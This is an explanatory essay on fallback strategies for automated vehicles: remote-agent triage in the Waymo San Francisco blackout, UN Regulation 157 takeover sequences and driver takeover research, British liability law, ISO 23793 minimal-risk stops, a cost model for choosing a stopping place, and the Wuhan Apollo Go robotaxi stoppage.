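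Better sorting can help the same staff do more. *FleetAgent* (2026) presents a system that identifies which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator and gives the operator a quick explanation of the situation. During a blackout, an operator might first help a car blocking an ambulance, then the first car in each line, and leave cars that are in nobody's way until later. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems.

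If an agent confirms that a signal has lost power, the system can pass that answer to every car that reaches the junction in the next few minutes. In the example, the agents could keep up only if each answer released between four and five cars. Every car would also have to interpret the guidance the same way, and *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that such guidance still needs a formal definition to make it unambiguous to vehicles.

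The drawback of sharing an answer is that mistakes are no longer independent either. If agents are wrong 1% of the time, 200 cars that ask separately will receive about two wrong answers. If all 200 share one answer, there is a 1% chance that they all get a wrong one. The average is the same, but 200 cars making the same mistake is much worse to deal with. Since a shared answer saves so much work, the operator can have several agents check it, ideally using the cameras of different cars.

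**Asking less often.** In the earlier expected-loss example, a car that was 97% sure of a power cut did better to ask as long as the loss from waiting was under 20 units. A car should therefore consider the length of the queue, and go ahead on its own judgement when the wait gets too long. It can also become more certain without asking, by using the same burst of requests that overwhelms the agents. If dozens of other cars have just reported dark signals nearby, a power cut is by far the most likely explanation. At 99.5% certainty the expected loss from going falls to 5 units, and asking is no longer worthwhile even with no queue.

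Waymo's main change takes this approach. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up internal alerts for a sudden rise in questions about dead signals. But a blacked-out district can contain exceptions. One junction may still have power, and at another a police officer may be directing traffic, so that taking turns is wrong. The Taxi Workers Alliance quotes press reports, based on anecdotes from social media, that some Waymo cars drove through dark junctions without stopping on 20 December. A car that asks less often has fewer chances to catch that kind of error.

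Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having trouble. In the example, 20 agents can support about 180 cars that each need help every 4 minutes, so the operator would have to take about 620 cars off the road within minutes.

Withdrawing the cars early leaves people without a ride when they may need one most. One San Francisco resident told Fortune that he had called an Uber to the airport because the outage had closed his railway station. An operator that reacts to the first few dark signals will also suspend its service for many small outages that its cars could have handled. Cooper testified that Waymo did not clear the streets at once because its protocol was to let passengers finish their trips. Cars on their way to a depot also cross the same dark junctions and may send the same requests, so parking nearby is often better if there is room.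 The city's reports peaked after the suspension, which suggests that Waymo suspended service too late for it to help quickly.

San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test them with local agencies. Koopman and Cummings would add permit requirements above a certain fleet size. Both the city and Koopman have an earthquake in mind, which could take down the wireless network along with the traffic lights. The cars would then be cut off from extra agents, shared answers and any order to withdraw. Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find an appropriate place to pull over, but hundreds of them would be looking for one at the same time, on streets that may be blocked.

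## Handing control back to the person in the driver's seat

A person in the driver's seat can take over without a network connection or a free agent at a support centre. But at Level 3 this person may have been watching a film for the last half hour, because they only have to respond when the car issues a transition demand (a request to take over). They then have to start driving within seconds, while the car is still moving, perhaps towards something its software cannot interpret.

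### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this handover in detail for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car for long periods without driver input. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and at first limited these systems to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments allows speeds of up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself during a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM). The systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Cars that use them will therefore rarely meet a dark traffic light but may well meet roadworks or worn lane markings.

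The regulation distinguishes planned from unplanned events. A planned event is one the system knows about in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The car has to issue the transition demand early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching emergency vehicle and a load falling off a lorry. For these, the car issues the demand as soon as it detects the event, so it issues no demand for roadworks it fails to recognise.

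If the driver does not respond, the sequence runs as follows:

| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other distractions on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the MRM and turns on the hazard lights |
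| At standstill | Switches the system off and stays where it is until someone moves it manually |

The car keeps driving for the first ten seconds. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. After a severe failure, it may start the MRM immediately.

The sequence ends and the system switches off when the driver takes hold of the steering wheel and the car detects at least one sign that they are attentive, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or checking the mirrors. Drivers can also override the system by steering, or by braking or accelerating while they hold the wheel.

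Before any transition demand, the car also has to check that someone could respond to it. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

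Ten seconds is the minimum wait before an ordinary MRM, and the regulation sets no maximum. The car should aim not to brake harder than 4 m/s², but it may do so for a very short time, for instance to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. Both figures appear to be current, since none of the summaries of four later supplements listed with GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022) mentions a change to either. The UN's vehicle forum is due to vote on further supplements in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

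### The distance covered before the car stops

At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres every second, so it covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The distance it then needs to stop depends on its speed v and its deceleration a:

d = v² / 2a = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 metres

The car therefore travels about 524 metres in the 19 seconds between the start of the demand and standstill. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. Both totals assume that the car holds its speed until the MRM begins, and they are shorter if it slows down earlier. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², the braking distance doubles.

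This is no problem for a motorway exit, because the car has several kilometres' notice from the map. An unplanned event may be much closer when the car detects it. If the sensors detect a blocked lane 250 metres ahead, the car will reach it in about seven seconds, before the MRM would have started. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without relying on the driver, at every speed at which it operates. If braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

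A transition demand is suitable only where the car can keep driving safely for at least ten seconds. It usually can when the road markings are worn on a straight, quiet road. It may not be able to when a row of cones is ambiguous, because it might have to choose a side before the driver has looked up. The car can gain time by slowing down, but the traffic behind then has to react too.

If the driver falls asleep or loses consciousness at 130 km/h, the car could travel more than two kilometres between the driver's last sign of availability and standstill. This assumes that the manufacturer uses the full 30 seconds for detecting signs of availability, the full 15 seconds of warning and the minimum ten seconds for the demand. A system that detects closed eyes could react much sooner.

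### The Level 3 cars that people can buy

Few private drivers have ever received a Level 3 transition demand. Honda brought the first Level 3 system to market in 2021, a system for traffic jams in 100 cars leased in Japan. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, notes that Level 3 systems in Japan must stop the car safely by themselves if necessary, which SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not require. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot. It later raised the system's maximum speed to 95 km/h and also offered it in California and Nevada. BMW introduced a system for speeds up to 60 km/h in its 7 Series in Germany in 2024.

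The choice of Level 3 cars narrowed in January 2026, when Mercedes-Benz said it would leave Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class for the time being. China may become a larger market. Its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and requires a Level 3 car to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) if the person in the driver's seat does not take over.

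With so few cars in use, most of what researchers know about takeovers comes from driving simulators.

### How quickly drivers respond

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) ran one of the best-known early experiments, *"Take Over!"*, with 32 people in a driving simulator. The automated car asked them to take over either five or seven seconds before it would reach an obstacle in their lane. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking more. A fast takeover therefore does not by itself show that the driver was ready, since the driver may have been rushed.

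Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device such as a phone or doing something else that took their eyes off the road. They responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to a purely visual request, and faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

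Drivers also took over sooner when the situation was more urgent. Many experimenters had put an obstacle in the road, so the average of 2.7 seconds is hard to apply to an ordinary handover. A driver who is asked to take over half a kilometre before a stretch of missing lane markings may not respond as quickly as one heading for a broken-down lorry.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested less urgent takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. In their simulator, 26 people travelled on a motorway at 70 mph and took over when asked, with nothing dangerous ahead. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

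On these figures, most drivers would take over well within the ten-second minimum in Regulation 157, but the slowest would not. A car that starts braking after ten seconds would have stopped on the motorway several seconds before the slowest driver took over. These participants had no reason to hurry, though, and a real car would have escalated its warnings after four seconds. I think the 25.7 seconds is evidence that some people respond late to a non-urgent request, but it does not predict how they would respond to a stronger warning, such as a vibrating seat.

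In *Transition to Manual* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared the simulator results with those of 12 drivers in a Tesla on a public motorway. The drivers on the road generally took over faster, but times in the two settings were strongly correlated, which supports the use of simulators. However, the Tesla's system was at Level 2, so its drivers were supposed to watch the road the whole time, and the comparison provides little evidence about people who are free to look away.

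### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

Experiments on handing control back to the driver usually measure how long the driver takes to first do something, such as brake or turn the wheel. At that point, the driver may still have little idea of what is around them.

In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long it takes to form a picture of the traffic. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road seen from the driver's position. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

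A driver who has to move left to avoid roadworks needs to know whether there is a car in the left-hand lane and how fast it is approaching. If these results carry over to the road, ten seconds is about enough to tell whether a car is there but not to judge its speed. The participants were also looking at the screen from the first frame, whereas a driver who is reading first has to put down the book and look up. But people can drive safely without being able to reconstruct the position of every car, so the test may demand more than a simple takeover does.

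Drivers also need time to regain control of the car. In a simulator study, another paper called *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after automation ended before their steering became stable. At 130 km/h, a car travels well over a kilometre in that time.

Under Regulation 157, the car checks the driver's gaze or head movement as well as their grip. But a person can stare at a row of cones without working out which lane is open, and the car cannot detect this. The regulation also lists the information the car must display, which includes the reason for an unplanned demand to take over only if a fault caused it. A driver who takes over at roadworks may therefore have to work out for themselves what the software could not resolve. A short message such as "lane markings unclear" would at least direct their attention, provided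 the software can identify the problem correctly.

Some drivers take over when they would do better not to. Karakaya ran four studies of cars performing an MRM, including a video survey, experiments on driver behaviour and a test from the point of view of surrounding traffic. Drivers often preferred a different manoeuvre from the car's, and this was the main reason they intervened. For example, they might want to drive on when the car is stopping.

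Taking over at that point can be difficult. After five seconds of braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s², the car is down to about 58 km/h. A driver who then pulls into the next lane may have traffic coming up behind at more than twice that speed. Karakaya concludes that the risk of a collision can be reduced in some circumstances, for example by a display with information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes to help the driver decide. Designers could also block the driver's controls for a time. SAE International allows this at Level 4, but under Regulation 157 the driver can generally override the system, with exceptions for imminent collisions and severe failures.

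### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with chemical plants and other industrial processes where computers had taken over most of the routine control. Designers automated the work because they considered operators unreliable, but left them the tasks the designers did not know how to automate. Operators therefore had to step in at the hardest moments.

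Automation also makes the operator worse at those tasks. Skills fade without use, and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it. An operator who takes over also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the situation that someone in continuous control would have. Bainbridge noted that operators in manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, while a driver may get ten seconds.

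A more reliable system can leave the driver less prepared to take over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver uses automated lane keeping for 100 hours a year. If the system issues an unplanned takeover request every five hours, the driver has 20 takeovers a year to learn from. If engineers reduce that to one request every 200 hours, the driver gets one every two years, and the remaining cases are likely to be the difficult ones. The improved system may still be much safer overall, because far fewer handovers can go wrong, but its designers can't assume that drivers will handle each one as well as before.

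The first of several replies to Bainbridge concerns warnings. The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues supports using sound and vibration, and the regulation requires a warning that the driver can feel within four seconds. These measures help people notice the demand to take over, but they don't help them judge the speed of a car in the mirror.

Driver monitoring addresses a different weakness: the person may be asleep or out of the seat. It lets the car check whether they are available before it urgently needs them to take over. However, a person absorbed in a film passes this check if they blink normally and move their head, as they should, since Level 3 allows them to watch it.

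A gradual transfer comes closest to addressing Bainbridge's concern about lost skill. After the driver takes over, Regulation 157 forbids the car to switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed, but it permits a corrective steering function that gradually reduces its support while the driver gets used to steering again. This might help with the unstable steering that Merat and colleagues measured, but it could also leave the driver unsure how much the car is still steering. The regulation presumably rules out a switch to ordinary lane keeping to avoid that confusion.

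Bainbridge recommended practice, either through regular periods of manual control or on a simulator. Airlines and power companies can order their staff to train, but nobody currently requires the owner of a Level 3 car to do so. Compulsory practice would also make the feature hard to sell, since people buy it to avoid driving. A Level 4 car avoids the problem for the person inside because its safety does not depend on them taking over. If the car calls a remote agent, some of the hardest cases go to that agent, but the operator can train its staff.

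### Who is responsible during a demand

In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, describes an ALKS as performing the driving task instead of the driver. Regulation 157 governs the approval of vehicles but leaves the rules on drivers' conduct to each country, so each country's law must define when the driver becomes responsible again.

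In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driver's seat the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised feature is driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving, but remains responsible for other things, including insurance. A company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle behaves.

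After a transition demand, the immunity continues for a set transition period, then generally ends whether or not the person has taken the wheel. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the person to prepare to take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally until the period ends, and it must be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond.

If the transition period is ten seconds and the car drifts out of its lane and hits another vehicle six seconds after the demand, the user-in-charge has committed no driving offence by still reading. If the same thing happens after twelve seconds, the law can treat that person as the driver, even if they haven't touched the controls and the software is still steering and braking. Prosecutors would still have to prove an offence, and somebody who had fallen unconscious would have a defence.

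The argument for this rule is that the person agreed to be available and then ignored a long, loud warning. A fixed period also makes clear when responsibility shifts. But the experiments suggest that people who respond in time may still not understand the scene when the period ends. The rule is easier to defend when someone ignored the demand than when they took the wheel after eight seconds and misjudged a gap three seconds later.

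A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims. The insurer pays when a listed or authorised vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so an injured person doesn't first have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The British government plans to bring all of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 into effect in the second half of 2027.

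Since 2017, German law has required drivers using an automated driving system to take over without delay when the car signals them to, and also when it is obvious that the conditions for using the system no longer apply. The second duty is hard to meet for a driver who is allowed to look away from the road. Someone reading a book would notice a violent jolt but probably not that the lane markings had disappeared.

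### The new UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum has since approved much broader rules that cover driverless vehicles as well as Level 3 cars. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. On 24 June 2026, the forum voted on two parallel texts with the same technical requirements.

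One is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it and under which they recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the countries present voted for it unanimously, so that many objections seem unlikely. The other text is a global technical regulation supported by the United States, China and Canada, among others. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates, which each country decides whether to write into its own law.

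The vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT writes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the new rules separate features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. If a feature needs one, the system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a controlled stop. SAE International has proposed clarifying that both types of feature must aim for a safe location when they leave their operational design domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026).

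Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let a feature with a fallback user hand over control as a proper response to instructions from police or others who direct traffic. This would help when the software cannot interpret a hand signal, since a person in the car can usually understand an officer, but not when the car wrongly treats the instruction as over, as the Waymo robotaxi did in May 2026.

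Regulation 157 will remain in force when the new regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new rules, so manufacturers could choose either route. Both regulations cover the approval and monitoring of vehicles, and national law will still determine who pays or goes to court after a failed handover.

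### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people near an automated system tend to take the blame for its failures, even when they had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares them to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. The blame that falls on the nearest human operator protects the technology and its maker. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which public accounts put much of the blame on operators and pilots who had been working with confusing automation.

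The Tempe crash fits her description in part. Uber's decisions about the software and the crew had contributed to the crash, but in 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator in the driver's seat was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

But the operator was paid to watch the road and had not been watching it. Elish's argument is strongest as an objection to blaming *only* the operator. It would apply more strongly to a Level 3 driver, whom the manufacturer has told not to watch and who then gets a few seconds to sort out a situation the software could not handle.

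Drivers had even less time in some American crashes involving driver assistance. In June 2022 NHTSA reviewed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles on or beside the road. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, which is too late for almost anyone to take over usefully.

But Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it constantly. The UN's rules for driver control assistance, published on EUR-Lex, also treat systems of this type as Level 2. In the crashes with available video, NHTSA found that an attentive driver could have seen the emergency scene about eight seconds before impact on average. These drivers would therefore have had longer to act than the moment of disengagement suggests if they had been looking.

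NHTSA's figure does not establish that the software switched itself off to shift the blame, which some people suspected after the finding. A driver who brakes or turns the wheel sharply at the last moment can also end the automation, and an average cannot show what happened in each car. If investigators recorded only whether the system was on at the instant of impact, they would wrongly count these crashes as manual driving.

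NHTSA requires manufacturers to report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if it was no longer in use at impact. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must have a dedicated data recorder that allows investigators to reconstruct the interactions between the system and the driver. Investigators can then establish when the takeover demand began and when the driver took over, but not whether the driver had understood the situation on the road by then.

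## Choosing where and how to stop

If nobody takes over, or nobody is in the driver's seat, the car has to choose a stopping place and get there using whatever systems still work. A driver with a flat tyre faces a similar choice: stop immediately and block the lane, or drive on to a lay-by and risk losing control. An automated car that cannot interpret a traffic light can usually still brake and steer normally, so it has many places to stop, while a car with broken sensors may have only one.

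### The stop types in ISO 23793

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, sorts minimal-risk manoeuvres (MRMs) into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets detailed requirements and tests for only the two simplest types, both of which end in a lane. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car brakes without following the lane. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane.

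The table lists what each manoeuvre physically depends on, including stops further from the traffic.

| Stop | What has to work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes and basic stability | The car leaves its lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and a way to locate the lane | The car blocks the lane |
| Shoulder stop | All of these, plus enough power to keep moving and sensors that cover the next lane, the traffic behind and the shoulder itself | The car may have to cross other traffic |
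| Lay-by or parking area | All of these for longer, plus a map of suitable places | The car drives further while something is wrong |

A straight stop can go wrong even on a gentle bend. A car that brakes from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² travels about 96 metres before it stops. If the road curves with a radius R of 1,000 metres and the car goes straight on for a distance d, it ends up off its line by roughly

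d² / 2R = 96² / 2,000 ≈ 4.6 metres,

which is more than the width of a lane. It would finish in the next lane or against the barrier.

An in-lane stop may not need painted lines, because ISO's definition of a lane boundary also includes crash barriers, magnetic markers and the car's position on a digital map. A car that stops because the paint has worn away may therefore still be able to stay in its lane.

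ISO gives only an outline of how to choose among the types. The system should select the type that best reduces risk, given the state of the car and the traffic, and keep looking for ways to reduce it further. It may change type during the manoeuvre. The software could first rule out the stops that the car can no longer perform, then the places it cannot reach or check, and compare the risks of the remaining options. After the collision with the deer, for example, the car might begin an in-lane stop because it cannot check the way to the shoulder. If a camera that still works then gives a clear view of an empty lay-by ahead, the car could go there instead.

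The aim is to stop in the safest way possible, which is often not the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to do so, for instance by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal. Its normal collision avoidance keeps running separately while it stops.

ISO also distinguishes these manoeuvres from temporary stops. A robotaxi that waits at a dark traffic light for an agent's answer is not performing an MRM, because it can still drive and is still inside its operational design domain. Once an MRM starts, however, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot return to normal operation automatically. Starting an MRM a few seconds before the answer arrives may therefore turn a short wait into a long one. ISO does not specify when an MRM should start, saying that the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the triggers.

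### Smith's ranking and the missing standard

SAE International's definition of the minimal-risk condition (MRC) does not specify where the car should stop either. In the Stanford Center for Internet and Society essay that contains the deer example, Bryant Walker Smith proposed two remedies. The first was a ranking of stopping places that might qualify, depending on the circumstances. His examples, in order, are stopping in place, in an active traffic lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a car park and in front of a hospital emergency department. A hospital would suit a passenger who has fallen ill, but most automated cars would have no reason to drive to one because of a sensor failure.

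His second proposal was to split the MRC into two concepts:

- The *attainable* condition is the best the car can reach, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
- The *expected* condition is the one it should reach, given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, but with a driving system that works.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same is true if a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everyone. After the deer strike, a stop in the lane may be the best the system can attain, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because only the loss of the system's own sensors prevents it. The system should still stop as safely as it can, and Smith would count the result as a system failure, though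 not necessarily a blameworthy one.

He argues that without this distinction the definition of Level 4 becomes circular. If the MRC that a Level 4 system must reach is whatever state it can reach at the time, any system that reliably stops meets the requirement, even if it can only stop in its lane. But a car that stops in its lane when the driver fails to respond has long been the standard example of Level 3. A manufacturer could also lower the requirement by leaving out a backup power supply, since the car could then do less after a power failure.

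Smith therefore proposes that, at a minimum, the car should stop outside an active traffic lane unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. This gives an assessor a test that does not depend on the manufacturer's design. He concedes that the driving system can be hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

The proposal also leaves open how far the car should drive to reach a better stopping place. If the next shoulder is three kilometres away, an assessor could argue either that the surroundings prevent a better stop or that the car should have continued to the shoulder. The answer depends on how dangerous driving that distance would be compared with waiting in the lane.

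### Shoulders, refuge lanes and safe harbours

The road itself limits how good a stop can be. In *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues (2026), most of them highway engineers in Valencia, compared three kinds of stopping place for motorways:

- The *hard shoulder* is available most often and is the riskiest of the three, because traffic passes close by. It may also be too narrow, or have a barrier in the way.
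- An *emergency refuge lane* is a strip of parking slots beyond the shoulder, which stays free. It is further from the traffic but has no barrier to protect it.
- A *safe harbour* is a parking area inside a motorway junction, usually behind a barrier. It is the safest place to wait, but a car with a fault may not be able to reach it.

The researchers also describe a longer ranking that BSI published in 2024. It lists, from lowest to highest risk, designated parking areas, lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads, bus or cycle lanes, and stops that completely block a traffic lane. Weather, traffic, the shape of the road, the number of passengers and the cargo can change the risk of stopping in a particular place. BSI also combines the manoeuvre and the stopped condition into a single "minimal risk event", so that designers consider the danger of reaching a safe place when they choose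 it.

García and colleagues ran a parking experiment to find out how long the slots in a refuge lane should be. Three people drove their own cars along a simulated shoulder at 10, 20 and 30 km/h, then swerved around a parked car and stopped in front of it. Each driver made ten stops at each speed. At 10 km/h, a car needed a slot of about 10 to 11 metres on average. At 30 km/h, the averages for the three cars were between 12.4 and 12.9 metres, and the researchers recommend at least 13.

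Thirteen metres is barely more than the average stop lengths at 30 km/h, and individual stops varied. If the lengths were normally distributed, between 30% and 45% of stops at that speed would have needed more than 13 metres. All the cars were also undamaged and driven by people. García and colleagues acknowledge that a car with serious sensor faults may need more room, and that a breakdown lorry needs space too. Approaching more slowly would help, but a slower car takes longer to clear the shoulder.

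The space between the slip roads determines how many cars a safe harbour can hold. The researchers calculate that, where the exit and entrance slip roads both have tight bends (a radius of 50 metres), it could hold 12 cars if the roads are 125 metres apart, 30 at 150 metres and 100 at 250 metres. A refuge lane in the 125-metre space would hold about seven cars, so building a safe harbour there would gain little.

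These numbers matter most in bad weather, when many cars may leave their operational design domain at once. The researchers expect such cars to move onto the shoulder and drive along it slowly until they find a free place. A car would have to know in advance which places were free, or it might pass several full ones while its view of the road got worse. Nobody yet knows how many places a motorway would need. Safe harbours would also require extra entrances along slip roads, which many design standards forbid. The study's designs are proposals that no fleet of automated cars has tried.

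### The cost of one stop

A car that compares stopping places has to weigh the danger of getting to each one against the danger of waiting there. Let M be the risk of the manoeuvre, r the risk per minute once the car has stopped, and t the resolution time, which runs until it moves on or someone removes it. The cost of the stop is then

C = M + r × t.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping in the lane costs 0.5 units for the manoeuvre and 1 unit for every minute of waiting. The nearest shoulder is 400 metres away. Getting there costs 3 units, because the car has to change lanes, but waiting there costs only 0.05 units a minute. The two stops cost the same when

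0.5 + t = 3 + 0.05t, so t = 2.5 / 0.95 ≈ 2.6 minutes.

If help takes longer than that, the shoulder is better. The table also includes a parking area two kilometres away. Reaching it counts as 6 units, and waiting there adds 0.005 units a minute.

| Resolution time | Traffic lane | Shoulder | Parking area |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| 5 minutes | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 30 minutes | 30.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
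| 2 hours | 120.5 | 9.0 | 6.6 |

The parking area is a better place to stop than the shoulder only if the car will be stopped for more than about 67 minutes. The drive there may well be worthwhile for a car that needs a breakdown lorry, but a car that only needs an answer from an agent should stop much closer.

The car cannot know t in advance, so it has to use an estimate, and the average matters more than the typical case. Suppose nine stops in ten end after one minute, but the tenth lasts 40 minutes. A designer considering only a typical stop would choose the lane, at 1.5 units against 3.1 for the shoulder. But the average stop lasts 4.9 minutes, so the lane averages 5.4 units and the shoulder 3.2. During a blackout that delays every answer, the estimate should rise and the cars should pull over sooner.

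Faults change M. If the car has lost the sensors on its right side, M for the lane change might be 12 units instead of 3, and the shoulder would be better only if help took longer than about 12 minutes. In the lane, r is higher on a busy motorway than on a quiet street, which favours the shoulder.

The formula treats every minute as equally dangerous, though the first may be the most dangerous because the drivers behind have not yet noticed the stationary car. It also leaves out who bears the risk. Its main use to a designer is to show that the best place to stop depends on how quickly somebody can help, which the driving software does not control.

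### The robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic lanes in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some for a long time. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, while Carscoops gives a figure of about 200. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the cars from behind.

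One passenger's car stopped on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing on both sides. Calls on the car's telephone kept cutting off. By his account in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, the car drove itself to the shoulder at about 10 p.m., after he had been stuck for nearly two hours. He was still afraid to get out, and stayed inside until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that this car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded.

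The car could therefore reach the shoulder in the end. It may have been able to from the start, unless whatever got it moving again also restored something it had been missing. With the invented numbers above, two hours in the lane would have been more than 13 times as bad as two hours on the shoulder.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's news outlet that so many cars probably stopped at once because they had lost communication with Baidu's central systems. He thought they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The passenger on the ring road had received an automated message about a "network issue". In July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated, without naming a source, that the lost connection had triggered a "minimal risk strategy", which made the cars stop where they were.

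The other explanation is that Baidu's engineers stopped the cars. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that engineers, without permission, ordered moving cars to stop on the spot so that they could collect data. Carscoops gives a similar account. This explanation is more credible because it is attributed to the investigation, whereas Zhu inferred a cause from the pattern of the stops, but it is still second-hand. Investigators expected to finish their report by the end of May, and in early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

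The two explanations call for different remedies. If the connection failed, Baidu had given its cars a poor fallback, and they should have been able to find the shoulder on their own. If engineers ordered the cars to stop, the order may have bypassed a good method the cars already had for choosing where to stop. Baidu would then need to limit who can send such an order and have the cars treat it as a request to stop at the next suitable place.

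China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving deals mainly with the first problem. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) describes the draft completed in June 2026, which allows remote assistance but does not let the driving system depend on it. If the connection is unstable or the assistance fails, the car must respond suitably by itself, for example by stopping safely. As 王 describes it, the draft would not obviously have prevented an engineer from ordering a hundred cars to stop in their lanes.

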